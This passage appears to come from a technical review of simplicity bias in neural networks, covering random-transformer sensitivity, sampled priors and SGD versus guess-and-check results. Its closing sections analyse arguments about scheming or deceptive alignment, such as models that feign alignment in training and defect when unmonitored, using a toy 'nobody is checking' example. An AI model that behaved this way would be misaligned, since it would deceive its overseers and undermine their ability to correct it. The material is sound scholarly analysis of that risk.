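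2. Adding up this probability over all positions, all $L$ layers and all the strings one flip away from a given string still gives a small total when $N$ is large and $D$ is large compared with $L$.
3. When no near-zero variance occurs, the magnification grows more slowly than $N$, so the effect of a flip still shrinks to zero. The given string then has sensitivity 0, meaning that no single flip changes its answer.
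4. The failure probabilities, added up over all lengths, have a finite sum. By a standard result in probability theory, the Borel–Cantelli lemma, a random transformer then fails at only finitely many lengths.

It follows that, with probability 1, a random transformer has at least

$$N^{\frac{D-1}{2L}-5}$$

strings of sensitivity 0 at every sufficiently large $N$. For a 12-layer network with $D = 768$, this is about $N^{27}$. For two layers and $D = 16$ the exponent is negative, so the theorem does not guarantee a single such string.

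### Why "first bit" is excluded and majority is not

The theorem depends on a function's sensitivity profile, which lists how many strings have each sensitivity. The average hides this information, as seven-bit examples show:

| Function | Strings with sensitivity 0 | Other strings | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 128 | none | 0 |
| 1 only if all bits are 1 | 120 | 7 with sensitivity 1, one with 7 | 0.11 |
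| Copy the first bit | 0 | 128 with sensitivity 1 | 1 |
| Majority | 58 | 70 with sensitivity 4 | 2.19 |
| Parity | 0 | 128 with sensitivity 7 | 7 |

The function that copies the first bit has no string of sensitivity 0, because flipping that bit always changes the answer. The same is true of parity and of the parity of any chosen subset of the bits. For all these functions, almost every weight setting fails once the strings are long enough, so a random draw has probability 0 of giving a network that computes one of them at every length.

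The theorem does not rule out majority, even though majority is more sensitive on average than copying a bit. Only strings with nearly equal numbers of ones and zeros are sensitive, and at 101 bits about 84% of strings have no sensitivity. Kövér and colleagues conjecture that the weights that compute majority have positive volume. They have not proved it, because having enough insensitive strings is necessary but not sufficient.

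Kövér and colleagues show that random transformers are biased toward insensitive strings by comparing them with random Boolean functions. In a truth table filled in by coin flips, a string has sensitivity 0 with probability $2^{-N}$, because all $N$ of its neighbours must share its output. There are $2^N$ strings, so the expected number with sensitivity 0 is 1 at every length. About 37% of functions have none, and only about one in 9 million has ten or more. If the exponent in the theorem is positive, the number of such strings in a random transformer exceeds any fixed number once $N$ is large enough.

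### The limit of long strings and experiments at fixed length

This result concerns fixed weights and increasingly long strings, whereas a sampling experiment fixes the number of bits. At a fixed length, a transformer's output changes continuously with its weights, except where a normalization divides by zero. If one setting of the weights computes a function with no output on the decision threshold, all nearby settings compute the same function, so its volume is not zero. Transformers with layer normalization can express parity, so $P(f)$ for seven-bit parity should be positive in a large enough transformer, though perhaps far too small to measure. The theorem implies that the volume of weights computing parity shrinks to zero as the strings get longer.

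The proof does not establish how quickly this happens. Its constant $C$ includes a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the attention matrices. For two layers, $D = 64$ and attention matrices of norm 1, that factor can be as large as $10^{222}$. The real length thresholds are probably much shorter, but the proof does not give them. The margin also matters, because the usual sampling experiment thresholds the output at zero, so even a tiny change in the output can flip the answer.

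Kövér and colleagues drew 500 random transformers with two to six layers from each of four weight distributions (uniform, Gaussian and the two Xavier forms), and measured the sensitivity of sampled 100-bit strings. The great majority had a sensitivity of 0 or close to it for all four distributions. This skew is stronger than the theorem predicts, and they suspect that the number of insensitive strings grows exponentially with $N$. The experiments used a small positive $\epsilon$, so they do not directly test the harder case of the theorem.

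The training results show that 100 bits is far from the theorem's limit. Every transformer trained on "copy the first bit" or majority learned its function perfectly, while those trained on parity failed. The theorem excludes copying the first bit and parity for the same reason, so it cannot explain why only parity was hard at this length. Average sensitivity, which is 1 for copying the first bit and 100 for parity, is a better candidate explanation.

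### Evidence from trained networks

Two studies from 2026 compare architectures on parities and other functions that depend on only some of the input bits. They measure training outcomes, so they give only indirect evidence about the prior.

In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) flipped random input bits in the training data and tested whether the networks still learned the original function. When that function was the majority of five bits out of 20 or 40, the median of 300 transformers did better than the best of 300 LSTMs at modest noise levels. Transformers also learned the parity of four bits out of 20 more often than LSTMs did, but they usually failed on functions that assign a random output to each combination of a few bits.

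This failure is consistent with a bias towards low sensitivity, because noise often makes a simpler function the best predictor. Suppose the target gives 1 only if three particular bits are all 1, and each bit flips with probability 0.25. When all three noisy bits are 1, the original bits were all 1 only 42% of the time, so the best guess is always 0. Parity and odd-sized majority do not have this problem, because the best predictor under noise is still the function itself. LSTMs, which have less of this bias, failed too, so the bias alone does not explain the results.

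*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared transformers with fully connected networks on the parity of half the bits in a string, with some labels wrong. The transformers were more robust to noise, but the fully connected networks learned larger parities when they had more data. This pattern would be expected if transformers had the stronger simplicity bias. However, the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings, and on large datasets they often had not fitted the training examples when training stopped. Slow optimization could explain much of the difference.

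### Functions that still need counting

For convolutional networks, there is no direct count of $P(f)$ on Boolean inputs. For LSTMs there is a figure for five-bit parity, and for transformers only an upper limit for the same function. *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks* comes close to providing a direct count for small recurrent networks. It trained all 4,096 wirings of four neurons on all 65,536 functions of four bits, from ten random starts. Every wiring learned the two constant functions, most functions could be learned by only a few wirings, and short loops between neurons helped. These results show which functions a wiring can learn, but not how much of its weight space each function occupies. Drawing $10^8$ sets of random weights for one wiring would measure this, because four-bit functions are few enough to count.

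Bhattamishra and colleagues sampled 10 million random transformer initializations to look for parity. If their program had counted how often each five-bit truth table appeared, those samples would have been enough for a rank plot down to a probability of about $10^{-6}$. This plot would show how much of the transformers' low sensitivity comes from constant functions and how much from rules that depend on the input.

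## Checking whether trained networks follow the sampled prior

Sampling untrained networks helps to explain trained ones only if training produces the functions that fit the data in roughly the proportions the prior gives them. To test this, an experimenter fixes a training set $S$ and estimates two probabilities for each function $f$ that fits it. One is the sampled posterior $P(f)/P(S)$ from the start of the report. The other is the fraction of random initializations from which training ends at $f$.

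### Two functions that both fit

The two-input perceptron without a bias term is small enough to calculate both the sampled posterior and the distribution of functions that training finds. Suppose the training examples are inputs 10 and 11, both labeled 1. Only two of the perceptron's functions fit them, "$x_1$ or $x_2$" with prior probability 1/4 and "$x_1$" with 1/8, so their sampled posterior probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. The two functions differ only on input 01, where the output depends on the sign of $w_2$.

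The perceptron starts training from random Gaussian weights. Each tiny step adds a small multiple of every misclassified input to the weights, and training stops as soon as both examples are right. If only 11 is wrong at the start, both weights rise equally until their sum is just above zero. At that point $w_2$ is still negative, so the trained perceptron computes "$x_1$".

| Examples right at the start | Share of starts | End at "$x_1$ or $x_2$" | End at "$x_1$" |
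|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 37.5% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Only 11 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 0 |
| Only 10 | 12.5% | 0 | 12.5% |
| Neither | 37.5% | 19.9% | 17.6% |
| Total | 100% | 57.4% | 42.6% |

Training favors the same function as the prior, but less strongly. The result also depends on when training stops, because cross-entropy loss never reaches zero and training can continue after the network classifies both examples correctly. The example 11 then keeps increasing $w_2$ until it is positive, and every run ends at "$x_1$ or $x_2$".

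In this example the two priors differ only by a factor of 2, so the details of training matter a lot. In larger networks, the priors of functions that fit the training data can differ by dozens of orders of magnitude. In 2020, Mingard and colleagues argued that training should reach a function with a vastly larger volume from vastly more starting points, whatever the details of training. This argument is heuristic, and it implies that agreement between trained networks and the prior should weaken when the volumes are closer in size.

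### Evidence that training follows the prior

In 2018, Valle Pérez and colleagues compared trained networks with the normal approximation on seven-bit functions. How well the two agreed depended on the weight variance used in the approximation, so the comparison tested the approximation as much as it tested SGD.

In the much larger 2020 study, Mingard and colleagues trained a million networks, each with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units, to tell odd from even handwritten digits using 10,000 MNIST images. They stopped each run at the first pass through the data with no training errors and recorded the network's labels on 100 test images. Each pattern of 100 labels counted as one function, so about $10^{30}$ functions fitted the training set. They also drew a million samples from the posterior of the infinitely wide network. To avoid the errors of expectation propagation, they used squared-error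 loss, which pushes outputs toward −1 and +1 rather than merely toward the right signs.

The two samples had 913 functions in common. These made up 99.96% of the sampled posterior and 97.7% of the trained networks. A few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability in both samples, and the two probabilities for each function usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.61% for the posterior and 1.88% for SGD.

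This agreement is impressive given that there are $10^{30}$ functions, but the 913 functions are not independent evidence. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images were nearly independent, so multiplying the error rates of individual images gave a good estimate of a function's probability. The comparison therefore mostly shows that both methods tend to misclassify the same few digits at similar rates. This similarity is real, though one would expect some of it from any two accurate classifiers.

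The correlation also held for clothing images with fully connected and convolutional networks, for film reviews with an LSTM, and for a small set of radar signals. It held for four common variants of SGD, including Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. Adding max pooling to the convolutional network made the same accurate function more probable under both the posterior and Adam. The test sets had only 50 or 100 examples, because doubling a test set roughly squares the number of runs needed.

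Agreement was much worse when the labels were noisy. After Mingard and colleagues randomized 20% of the training labels, the trained networks averaged 13.4% test error, compared with 5.8% for the posterior. Training found nearly all the functions that were common in the posterior, but these made up only 24.3% of the training results, and the rest were functions missing from the posterior sample. This fits the heuristic argument, because with noisy labels the functions that fit the training data have more similar probabilities.

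Smaller deviations appeared with clean labels. With Adam and cross-entropy loss, average error rose from 1.13% to 2.67% as the batch size, the number of examples per training step, rose from 32 to 512. The prior is the same for every batch size, so these differences must come from training. The distribution predicted by the theory of gradient descent in infinitely wide networks with infinitesimal steps was also narrower than the posterior. It missed functions that made up 22.5% of the posterior's probability and 34.2% of SGD's.

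### Changing the prior

Each of these experiments compares training with a single prior. A stronger test is to change the prior and see whether the trained networks change with it. In 2025, Mingard and colleagues did this with the ten-layer tanh network on seven input bits, whose prior is nearly flat in complexity at weight scale 1 and favours complex functions at scale 8. For each target function, they trained the network from 1,000 random starts on 64 of the 128 inputs, stopping when it first fitted them, and measured the error on the other 64.

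On simple targets, the network with scale 1 generalized much better than the network with scale 8. It usually learned a function simpler than the target, while the network with scale 8 learned one more complex than the target. The difference shrank as the targets became more complex, and both networks generalized poorly on very complex targets. In a related experiment with 100 training inputs, all the functions learned in $10^4$ runs at scale 1 had an LZ complexity of about 70 or less, and all those learned in $10^4$ runs at scale 8 had one of about 70 or more. Both networks had the same training data and could express functions above and below that complexity.

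Mingard and colleagues also discarded all solutions above a complexity limit. The error was lowest when the limit equalled the target's complexity. Raising the limit further hardly affected the network with scale 1, which rarely learned complex functions anyway. For a learner that picks uniformly among the functions that fit, the error rose in proportion to the limit.

They then tried to predict the complexity of the learned functions from the prior. A function that is wrong on a fraction $\epsilon$ of all inputs fits $m$ random examples with probability of about $(1-\epsilon)^m$, the same factor that Schwartz and colleagues used in 1990. Mingard and colleagues grouped functions by complexity and estimated

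$$P(K \mid S) \propto P(K)\,\big\langle (1-\epsilon)^m \big\rangle_5$$

where the brackets denote an average over the five functions of complexity $K$ that are closest to the target. The first factor depends only on the network and the second only on the data. The predictions followed the main trends in the trained networks for several targets and training set sizes, at both weight scales.

The calculation is rougher than the formula makes it look. At high complexities, nearly all functions disagree with the target on about half of the inputs, so the five closest are not representative. Mingard and colleagues assumed that the estimate would still be roughly proportional to the true average, and found that using one function or fifty instead of five changed little. The factor $(1-\epsilon)^m$ is also inexact when the examples are half of all the inputs. A function with five errors among the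 128 inputs has a probability of 0.029 of matching the target on 64 distinct examples, but the formula gives 0.078.

The weight scale sets the starting point of training as well as the prior. With large weights, many tanh units start on the flat parts of their curve, where gradients are small, so some of the difference in generalization could come from worse training rather than a worse prior. It would be cleaner to sample random networks that fit a smaller training set and compare their errors with those of trained networks at each scale. Test error also increased with weight scale and depth on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but these experiments have the same problem.

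### Drawing weights until they fit

Drawing random weights until a network fits the data is also a learning algorithm, known as guess and check. Berchenko (2024), in *Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning*, proved that a version of it for Boolean functions need not overfit. The proof replaces networks with large random formulas made of ANDs and ORs. If the target function of $n$ bits needs $L$ operations, a random formula computes it with probability of at least about $(8n)^{-L}/4$, so the procedure stops after at most about $4(8n)^L$ attempts on average. A function that is right on at most a fraction $q$ of inputs fits $s$ random examples with probability at most $q^s$. The chance of returning such a function is therefore at most

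$$4\,(8n)^L\,q^s$$

The bound is small when $L$ is small compared with $s/\log n$. For images of 784 black or white pixels and a million examples, Berchenko puts the allowed complexity on the order of 350,000 operations, but calculating it from the bound gives only about 12,000 operations for 90% accuracy. With 32 examples, the bound cannot guarantee 90% accuracy even for a target with one operation.

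Chiang and colleagues reported in 2023 that, on small image tasks, networks found by guess and check had about the same average test accuracy as networks trained with SGD. They compared networks with similar loss, computed after dividing each network's output by a measure of the size of its weights. They proposed what is now called the volume hypothesis, which holds that weights that generalize well take up far more volume than weights that fit the training data but generalize badly. On this view, generalization comes mostly from the architecture, and SGD's own bias is secondary.

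Peleg and Hein (2024) repeated the comparison in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* and reached a different conclusion. They trained 2,000 small convolutional networks with SGD to separate 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, and found another 2,000 by guess and check, which draws random weights until a network fits the images. With weights initially drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as in the earlier work, SGD averaged 83.6% on test images and guess and check averaged 82.8%. With a standard initialization that makes the weights smaller, SGD reached 96.3%, while the guess and check result did not change, because the scale of the weights does not affect which labels such a ReLU network gives.

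Large starting weights produce large outputs, so an example's loss and gradient are close to zero as soon as it is on the correct side of the threshold, and training practically stops. Peleg and Hein regard this as a poor use of SGD. But Mingard and colleagues also deliberately stopped near the first fit in their main experiments, so part of the disagreement is about which training procedure to compare with the prior. With smaller weights, SGD continues to move the decision boundary away from the training examples after fitting them. The perceptron example above shows how much this continued training can matter. Peleg and Hein tested its effect directly by starting SGD from networks found by guess and check, and it improved almost all of them.

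The prior still accounts for a large part of the result. Chance accuracy is 50%, so random networks that fitted 16 images did about 33 points better than guessing, and SGD added about 13 more.

Adding units to each layer improved SGD on up to 32 training images but left guess and check unchanged, apart from a slight gain in the smallest convolutional networks. The probability that a random network fitted the data did not change with width either. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Adding layers made guess and check worse and made SGD worse or left it unchanged, so they attribute the harm to the architecture. Random deeper networks also fitted the data less often, which they take as a sign that deeper networks compute more complex functions. Another possible explanation is that deep ReLU networks collapse towards constant functions, because a nearly constant network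 cannot fit examples from two classes.

### Measuring volumes with a random walk

Guess and check becomes impractical beyond a few dozen examples, because the probability of fitting them falls roughly exponentially with their number. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* extended the comparison to 600 images in ten classes with the random walk from the previous section, the Wang–Landau algorithm, which physicists developed in 2001 to count the states of a system at each energy. Because every weight is −1 or +1, volume becomes a count. Let $g(A,Q)$ be the number of settings that classify $A$ training images and $Q$ test images correctly. The algorithm estimates $g$ as follows:

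1. Set the estimate of $g$ to 1 for every pair $(A,Q)$, and set a factor $c$ to $e \approx 2.718$.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, typically three to nine, and find the new pair $(A',Q')$.
3. Accept the flip with probability $\min\big(1,\; g(A,Q)/g(A',Q')\big)$. Otherwise undo it.
4. Multiply the estimate for the current pair by $c$, and record a visit to it.
5. When the walk has visited all pairs about equally often, erase the record of visits, replace $c$ with $\sqrt c$, and continue. Stop when $c$ is almost exactly 1.

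The walk visits all pairs equally often only when its estimates are proportional to the true counts. If one pair has a million times as many settings as another, independent draws would find the rare pair once for every million visits to the common one. With correct estimates, the walk visits both equally often, and the ratio of their estimates is a million to one.

To save time, the researchers looked only at networks with at most five training errors and at a ten-percentage-point range of test accuracies. They ran four or six walks in overlapping parts of this range, occasionally exchanging weight settings between them. The longest run still took 645 hours.

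The table compares two test accuracies for the smallest of the study's three networks. One is the most common accuracy among settings that fit every training image, and the other is the average after training by gradient descent on the full training set. The last column, calculated from the published accuracies, is the error rate of random sampling divided by that of gradient descent.

| Images | Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Gap in points | Ratio of error rates |
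|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| MNIST digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

The gap was smaller at 600 images than at 30 for all three networks on both datasets, though in a few cases it grew between 300 and 600. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* concludes that gradient descent's bias matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more with more data.

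The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the accuracy gaps suggest, because such gaps tend to shrink as both methods approach 100%. Measured by the ratio of error rates, gradient descent's advantage between 30 and 600 images grew on the digits and shrank on the clothing images for all three networks. Networks with weights of ±1 also need a modified form of gradient descent, so the baseline differs from ordinary training.

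Still, other results with larger training sets are consistent with this. A 2026 study by Yang and colleagues, summarized in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, used a simulation method from molecular physics to estimate the volume of weight space at each combination of training loss and test performance. In many of its models, the test performance with the largest volume at low training loss was similar to or better than that of carefully tuned SGD. In one model, this advantage disappeared when the network was wide enough. In the 2020 experiments on MNIST, the probabilities from training and from the posterior also agreed more closely as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images.

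### How long training remembers its starting point

If a trained network no longer depends on its initialization, its resemblance to random networks must have some cause other than keeping its initial function. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* measured how much the scale of the initial weights still affected a trained image classifier. The main network was a nine-layer residual network with batch normalization, trained on CIFAR-10 from 25 initial scales between 0.1 and 2.5.

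With plain SGD, a low learning rate and batches of 128 images, the network fitted more than 99.5% of the training images at every scale, but its test accuracy fell from 85% at the smallest scale to 59% at the largest. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 did not help. Under the same conditions, Adam and two other adaptive methods reduced the spread in test accuracy across scales to 4 to 5 points. SGD with a high learning rate, momentum, augmented images and a penalty on large weights removed the difference and reached 94.2%.

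The sampled prior cannot explain the 26-point spread. Batch normalization cancels the scale of the weights that feed into it, so batch-normalized networks should have nearly the same prior over labels at every initial scale. Larger initial weights slow training, because a step of a given size changes them by a smaller proportion. SGD can therefore start from nearly the same prior, fit the same data, and reach functions that generalize very differently. This is strong evidence that agreement with the prior depends on the training procedure. However, the experiment varied only the scale, so losing the effect of the initial scale does not mean that training removes every preference in the prior.

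### Where feature learning breaks the comparison

Except for the study of initial scale, these tests all compare trained networks with random ones that fit the training data perfectly, or almost perfectly in the infinite-width calculations. They use easy tasks and measure either average accuracy or the frequency of functions common enough to count. They can't show whether training and the prior give very rare functions similar probabilities. Accuracy is also a coarse measure, because two methods can make the same number of errors on different inputs.

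The comparisons with an infinitely wide network also leave out feature learning, in which SGD can change the hidden units of a network of ordinary size so that they respond to whatever matters for the task. In the infinite-width limit, conditioning on the training data changes the distribution of the outputs, but the hidden layers keep the same statistics and the kernel stays fixed. Feature learning should help with the parity of a few bits among many, discussed with the kernel eigenvalues.

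Drawing weights for a finite network does not have this limitation in principle, because selecting the networks that fit the training data also makes their hidden weights depend on that data. But direct sampling works only for tiny training sets, and the Wang–Landau walk has reached 600 images. Mingard and colleagues (2025) expect feature learning to be an important reason why neural networks outperform other methods on large datasets. If so, the gap between gradient descent and random sampling, which has been narrowing with more data, could widen again on tasks that benefit from feature learning, at dataset sizes where nobody can yet sample the posterior of a finite network.

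## Using the results in arguments about the goals AI systems acquire

An AI model can behave well in training for several reasons. It may want what its trainers want, or the reward that training gives for good behaviour. It may also have an unrelated long-term goal and behave well so that training does not change that goal, which researchers call scheming or deceptive alignment. All three kinds of model give the same outputs during training, so researchers cannot use the training data to tell them apart. Some have therefore turned to the network's prior, and both sides of the debate about scheming appeal to simplicity bias.

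### Arguments that training favours schemers

*How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) compares three kinds of model that all understand exactly what their trainers want. An internally aligned model stores the trainers' objective in full. A corrigibly aligned model stores a pointer to it, such as "whatever these people want". A deceptively aligned model stores some other long-term objective, such as collecting gold coins, and works out that it should behave well for now.

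Hubinger then treated each model as a combination of a world model, a procedure for finding good plans, and an objective. All three kinds of model need the same world model and procedure, so only the objective can make one kind simpler than another. The internally and corrigibly aligned models have to store more as the trainers' objective becomes more complicated. The deceptive model needs only the simplest possible long-term objective, so it is the simplest of the three when the training objective is complicated enough.

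This argument requires that the final model depend on properties such as simplicity and not on the route that training takes through weight space. Hubinger cited the finding of Mingard and colleagues that training reaches functions about as often as random sampling does. He took it as evidence that a Gaussian prior on the weights explains most of deep learning's inductive biases, and leaned slightly towards that view. He made a separate case for expecting deception if the route does matter, and that case does not use a prior over functions.

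Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that understands its own situation and was trained with standard methods. Carlsmith distinguishes two versions of the counting argument. In the strict version, many goals would lead a model to scheme and only a few specific goals would make it perform well without scheming, so training probably produces a schemer. Carlsmith hesitates to accept this because it treats every model as equally likely. In the hazy version, there are many ways to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong reason against it. Carlsmith finds this version persuasive but calls it unprincipled and informal.

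Carlsmith also cites the sampling work twice, once to support the idea that training behaves like drawing initial weights until they fit the data, and once to present the Boolean experiment with Lempel-Ziv complexity as evidence that simple functions have a higher prior probability. Carlsmith had not investigated this evidence in depth, and gave simplicity arguments little weight beyond the counting argument.

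### The overfitting parody

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied with a parody of the argument, in which networks should always overfit because far more functions fit the training data and fail elsewhere than fit it and generalize. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems with 19,999 possible answers each, so about $10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ functions fit the 992 examples. Almost all of these are wrong on nearly every other problem, yet such networks do generalize.

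Networks can also represent functions that fit the training data but generalize badly. Belrose and Pope cite work by Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for errors on held-out data and got weights that fitted the training set almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new examples. Belrose and Pope conclude that the counting argument fails because it relies on the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability. They put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares such arguments to the creationist claim that evolution cannot work because almost no sequences of amino acids make a useful protein.

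In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, Hubinger and others replied that the count should be of programs or weight settings, not functions. A simple function takes few bits to specify and leaves the rest free, so many more settings compute it. Settings that generalize can then outnumber those that overfit, and the essay's parody argument that networks should overfit fails. The original counting argument for scheming might survive if schemers also occupy more of weight space. Belrose denied that a framework built on Kolmogorov complexity is the right formalism for neural networks.

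The sampling experiments support both sides of this exchange. For ordinary networks, they refute the null model of a uniform distribution over functions, so Belrose and Pope are right that counting functions gives wrong predictions. The alternative is to weight each function by $P(f)$, but nobody has measured $P(f)$ for anything resembling a schemer.

### A toy example with made-up probabilities

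Suppose a network reads seven bits. The last bit gives the correct answer, and the first bit is 1 when nobody is checking. Training covers only the 64 inputs whose first bit is 0, and the network gets all of them right. About $1.8\times10^{19}$ functions fit these examples. One is the rule "copy the last bit", which also gives the correct answer when nobody is checking. Suppose another 10,000 are short rules that give the correct answer when someone is checking and serve some other goal when nobody is. The rest behave haphazardly on the inputs where nobody is checking.

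The probabilities in the two cases below are invented.

| Functions that fit | Number | Share if all are equally likely | Case A: $P(f)$ of each | Case A: share | Case B: $P(f)$ of each | Case B: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rule | 1 | $5\times10^{-20}$ | $10^{-6}$ | 99% | $10^{-6}$ | 9% |
| Short defecting rules | 10,000 | $5\times10^{-16}$ | $10^{-12}$ | 1% | $10^{-9}$ | 91% |
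| All others | $1.8\times10^{19}$ | almost 100% | $10^{-30}$ | 0.002% | $10^{-30}$ | 0.0002% |

If all functions are equally likely, the network almost certainly behaves haphazardly when nobody is checking, which is the overfitting prediction. Weighting functions by $P(f)$ removes that prediction in both cases. In case B, each defecting rule is a thousand times less probable than the steady one, but there are 10,000 of them, so together they are ten times as probable. A strong bias towards the single simplest function is therefore compatible with either steady behaviour or defection.

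Even a real simplicity-biased prior need not favour the steady rule. In the two-input perceptron without a bias term, let $x_1$ be the correct answer and let $x_2$ be 1 when nobody is checking. After training on inputs 00 and 10, the steady rule "$x_1$" has a posterior probability of 1/4, as calculated earlier. This is the same as if all four functions that fit the training data were equally likely.

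To get from the sampling experiments to a conclusion about goals, the simplicity argument needs four steps:

1. Small random networks favour simple truth tables.
2. Large trained models inherit this preference.
3. The simplicity that matters is the simplicity of a goal.
4. One of the candidate goals is simpler than the others.

### Step 1: small random networks favour simple truth tables

The experiments support this step well for fully connected ReLU networks and for tanh networks with ordinary weight scales, but other activation functions and weight variances weaken or remove the preference. *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, a summary written for an alignment audience, describes the evidence as highly suggestive but not definitive.

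Carlsmith reasonably doubts that the theory behind the result reveals much about neural networks in particular. The upper bound on $P(f)$ seems to apply to any distribution over weights, because one can always give the probable functions short codes. Carlsmith rightly finds the measurements with Lempel-Ziv complexity "more substantive and interesting", since that measure is defined independently of the prior.

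The argument about goals also needs the converse of the bound, that simple functions are likely, but this converse fails for parity. Copying a string of bits is also a simple rule, but a fully connected network trained to copy only odd numbers does not reliably copy even ones. Either a scheming model or an aligned one could be a similar exception.

### Step 2: large trained models inherit the preference

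If training samples from the prior over functions that fit, the training data drop out of the comparison between two functions $A$ and $B$ that agree on every training input:

$$\frac{P(A\mid S)}{P(B\mid S)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

More examples of the same kind never change this ratio. This reading of the sampling results is the most favourable to the simplicity argument, because it makes the prior decisive in the situation that leads people to worry about scheming.

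The evidence for the premise comes from small classification tasks, on which Mingard and colleagues usually found agreement to within a factor of ten. An error of that size could matter in case B, where the odds are ten to one, and the error could be larger on tasks that need feature learning. Sampling experiments on transformers have mostly measured sensitivity, and nobody can keep drawing random weights until some fit the training data of a large language model.

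Language models first learn to predict text, and further training then shapes how they act. That further training starts from the weights learned in the first stage, while the sampling experiments start from random ones. Treating the whole process as one draw from the initial distribution assumes that the order of training doesn't matter. Hubinger himself gave evidence against this assumption, noting that copies of the language model BERT that received the same further training sometimes generalized very differently.

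Carlsmith points out that such variation is compatible with the results of Mingard and colleagues. Sampling from a posterior also gives a different function on each draw, so differences between runs do not show that the route training takes matters. Carlsmith still guesses that it does, and thinks scheming is more likely if so, because a model could acquire a scheming goal early and then keep it.

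Gradient descent can also select between two models that both fit the data if one performs slightly better. Carlsmith imagines $2^{100}$ scheming goals for every non-scheming goal. If each training step can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to overcome those odds, and a large training run has far more. This works only if training gives schemers lower reward, for example because their extra reasoning takes up capacity that the task needs. The equation above omits such effects.

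### Step 3: the simplicity that matters is that of a goal

Sampling experiments measure how simple a network's outputs are over all its inputs. Hubinger's argument is about how much code is needed to write the algorithm, especially its objective. Carlsmith prefers to ask how many parameters the network uses to store it. These quantities can differ greatly, and no experiment on Boolean functions involves anything one could call a goal.

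The choice between describing a model by its goal and by its behaviour matters because the two descriptions favour different models. A goal such as "collect gold coins" takes few words, which favours the schemer. The schemer's behaviour is "do what the trainers want, except when it is safe to do otherwise", which is longer than the same rule without the exception, so describing behaviour favours the model that always does what the trainers want.

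One of Belrose and Pope's arguments against scheming is that networks are biased towards functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, while a schemer must change its behaviour drastically in response to subtle signs that it could escape. This is the argument against scheming most closely connected to the sampling evidence, since random ReLU networks and random transformers do have low sensitivity.

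The measures used in those experiments only partly support it. Consider three functions of seven bits that agree on most or all of the supervised inputs in the toy example:

| Function | LZ complexity | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the last bit | 21 | 1 |
| Copy the last bit if the first bit is 0, otherwise give its opposite | 28 | 2 |
| Copy the last bit, but give 0 if all seven bits are 1 | 21 | 1.08 |

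The function that reverses its answers whenever nobody is checking has twice the average sensitivity of the steady rule. The function with a single exception has almost the same average sensitivity as the steady rule and the same LZ complexity. A schemer that waits for one rare opportunity is more like the function with a single exception, so low average sensitivity is strong evidence against frequent switching but only weak evidence against a rare switch. Counting how often random networks compute the steady rule and the single-exception function would show whether their prior probabilities differ, even though their complexity measures are nearly the same.

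Belrose and Pope also doubt that a trained network has a separate goal. They describe a hospital planner that asks a language model for several plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to cause a malpractice lawsuit. The classifier's score is an explicit objective, but the planner's behaviour depends just as much on which plans the language model proposes. Given a huge number of proposals, the planner would find odd plans that fool the classifier, such as endlessly cleaning the operating room, rather than plans to blackmail the hospital's managers. On this view, a goal is a summary of behaviour, and it makes no sense to ask how simple the goal is before asking how simple the behaviour is.

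People don't keep their goals in a separate part of the mind either, yet they pursue long-term aims and sometimes deceive their supervisors. If an AI system does the same, its aims still need an explanation. But the objection does reject the assumption that two models can be identical in every part except the goal, and Hubinger's comparison depends on that assumption.

### Step 4: one candidate goal is simpler

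Carlsmith accepts that schemers can probably have simpler goals, but argues that the difference in simplicity is tiny. Every capable model already represents concepts such as honesty and reward in its world model, so a goal only needs to point to one of them. With $2^{50}$ concepts, an efficient code needs at most 50 bits on average to pick one. If each bit takes one parameter, the simplest scheming goal saves at most about 50 parameters, or one part in 20 billion of a trillion-parameter model.

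That makes the saving a negligible share of the network's capacity. Under a prior proportional to $2^{-K}$, however, saving 50 bits multiplies the probability by $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$. Carlsmith's calculation estimates how much better a model performs with 50 more parameters free, while the second estimates how much more often random weights produce the model. The sampling experiments concern the second quantity, so anyone who relies on them cannot dismiss 50 bits as small. But they do not show that making a goal 50 bits simpler multiplies $P(f)$ by $2^{50}$, since the fitted slope varies with the complexity measure.

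The same figures show why some commenters on Belrose and Pope's essay treat counting and simplicity arguments as two forms of the same argument. If every goal takes exactly 50 bits to specify, no goal is simpler than any other. Schemers as a group are still favoured by about $2^{50}$ to 1 if nearly all of the $2^{50}$ goals would lead to scheming. In both arguments, schemers are favoured because they can have almost any goal.

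Small changes to the assumptions can reverse the result. A schemer has to decide to play along and keep checking whether an opportunity is real. If the weights needed 60 additional bits to encode this reasoning (a made-up number, like the probabilities in the toy example), the odds would favour the non-schemer by about 1,000 to 1. Hubinger responds that a model with general planning ability does this reasoning as it runs, which takes computation but adds nothing to the weights.

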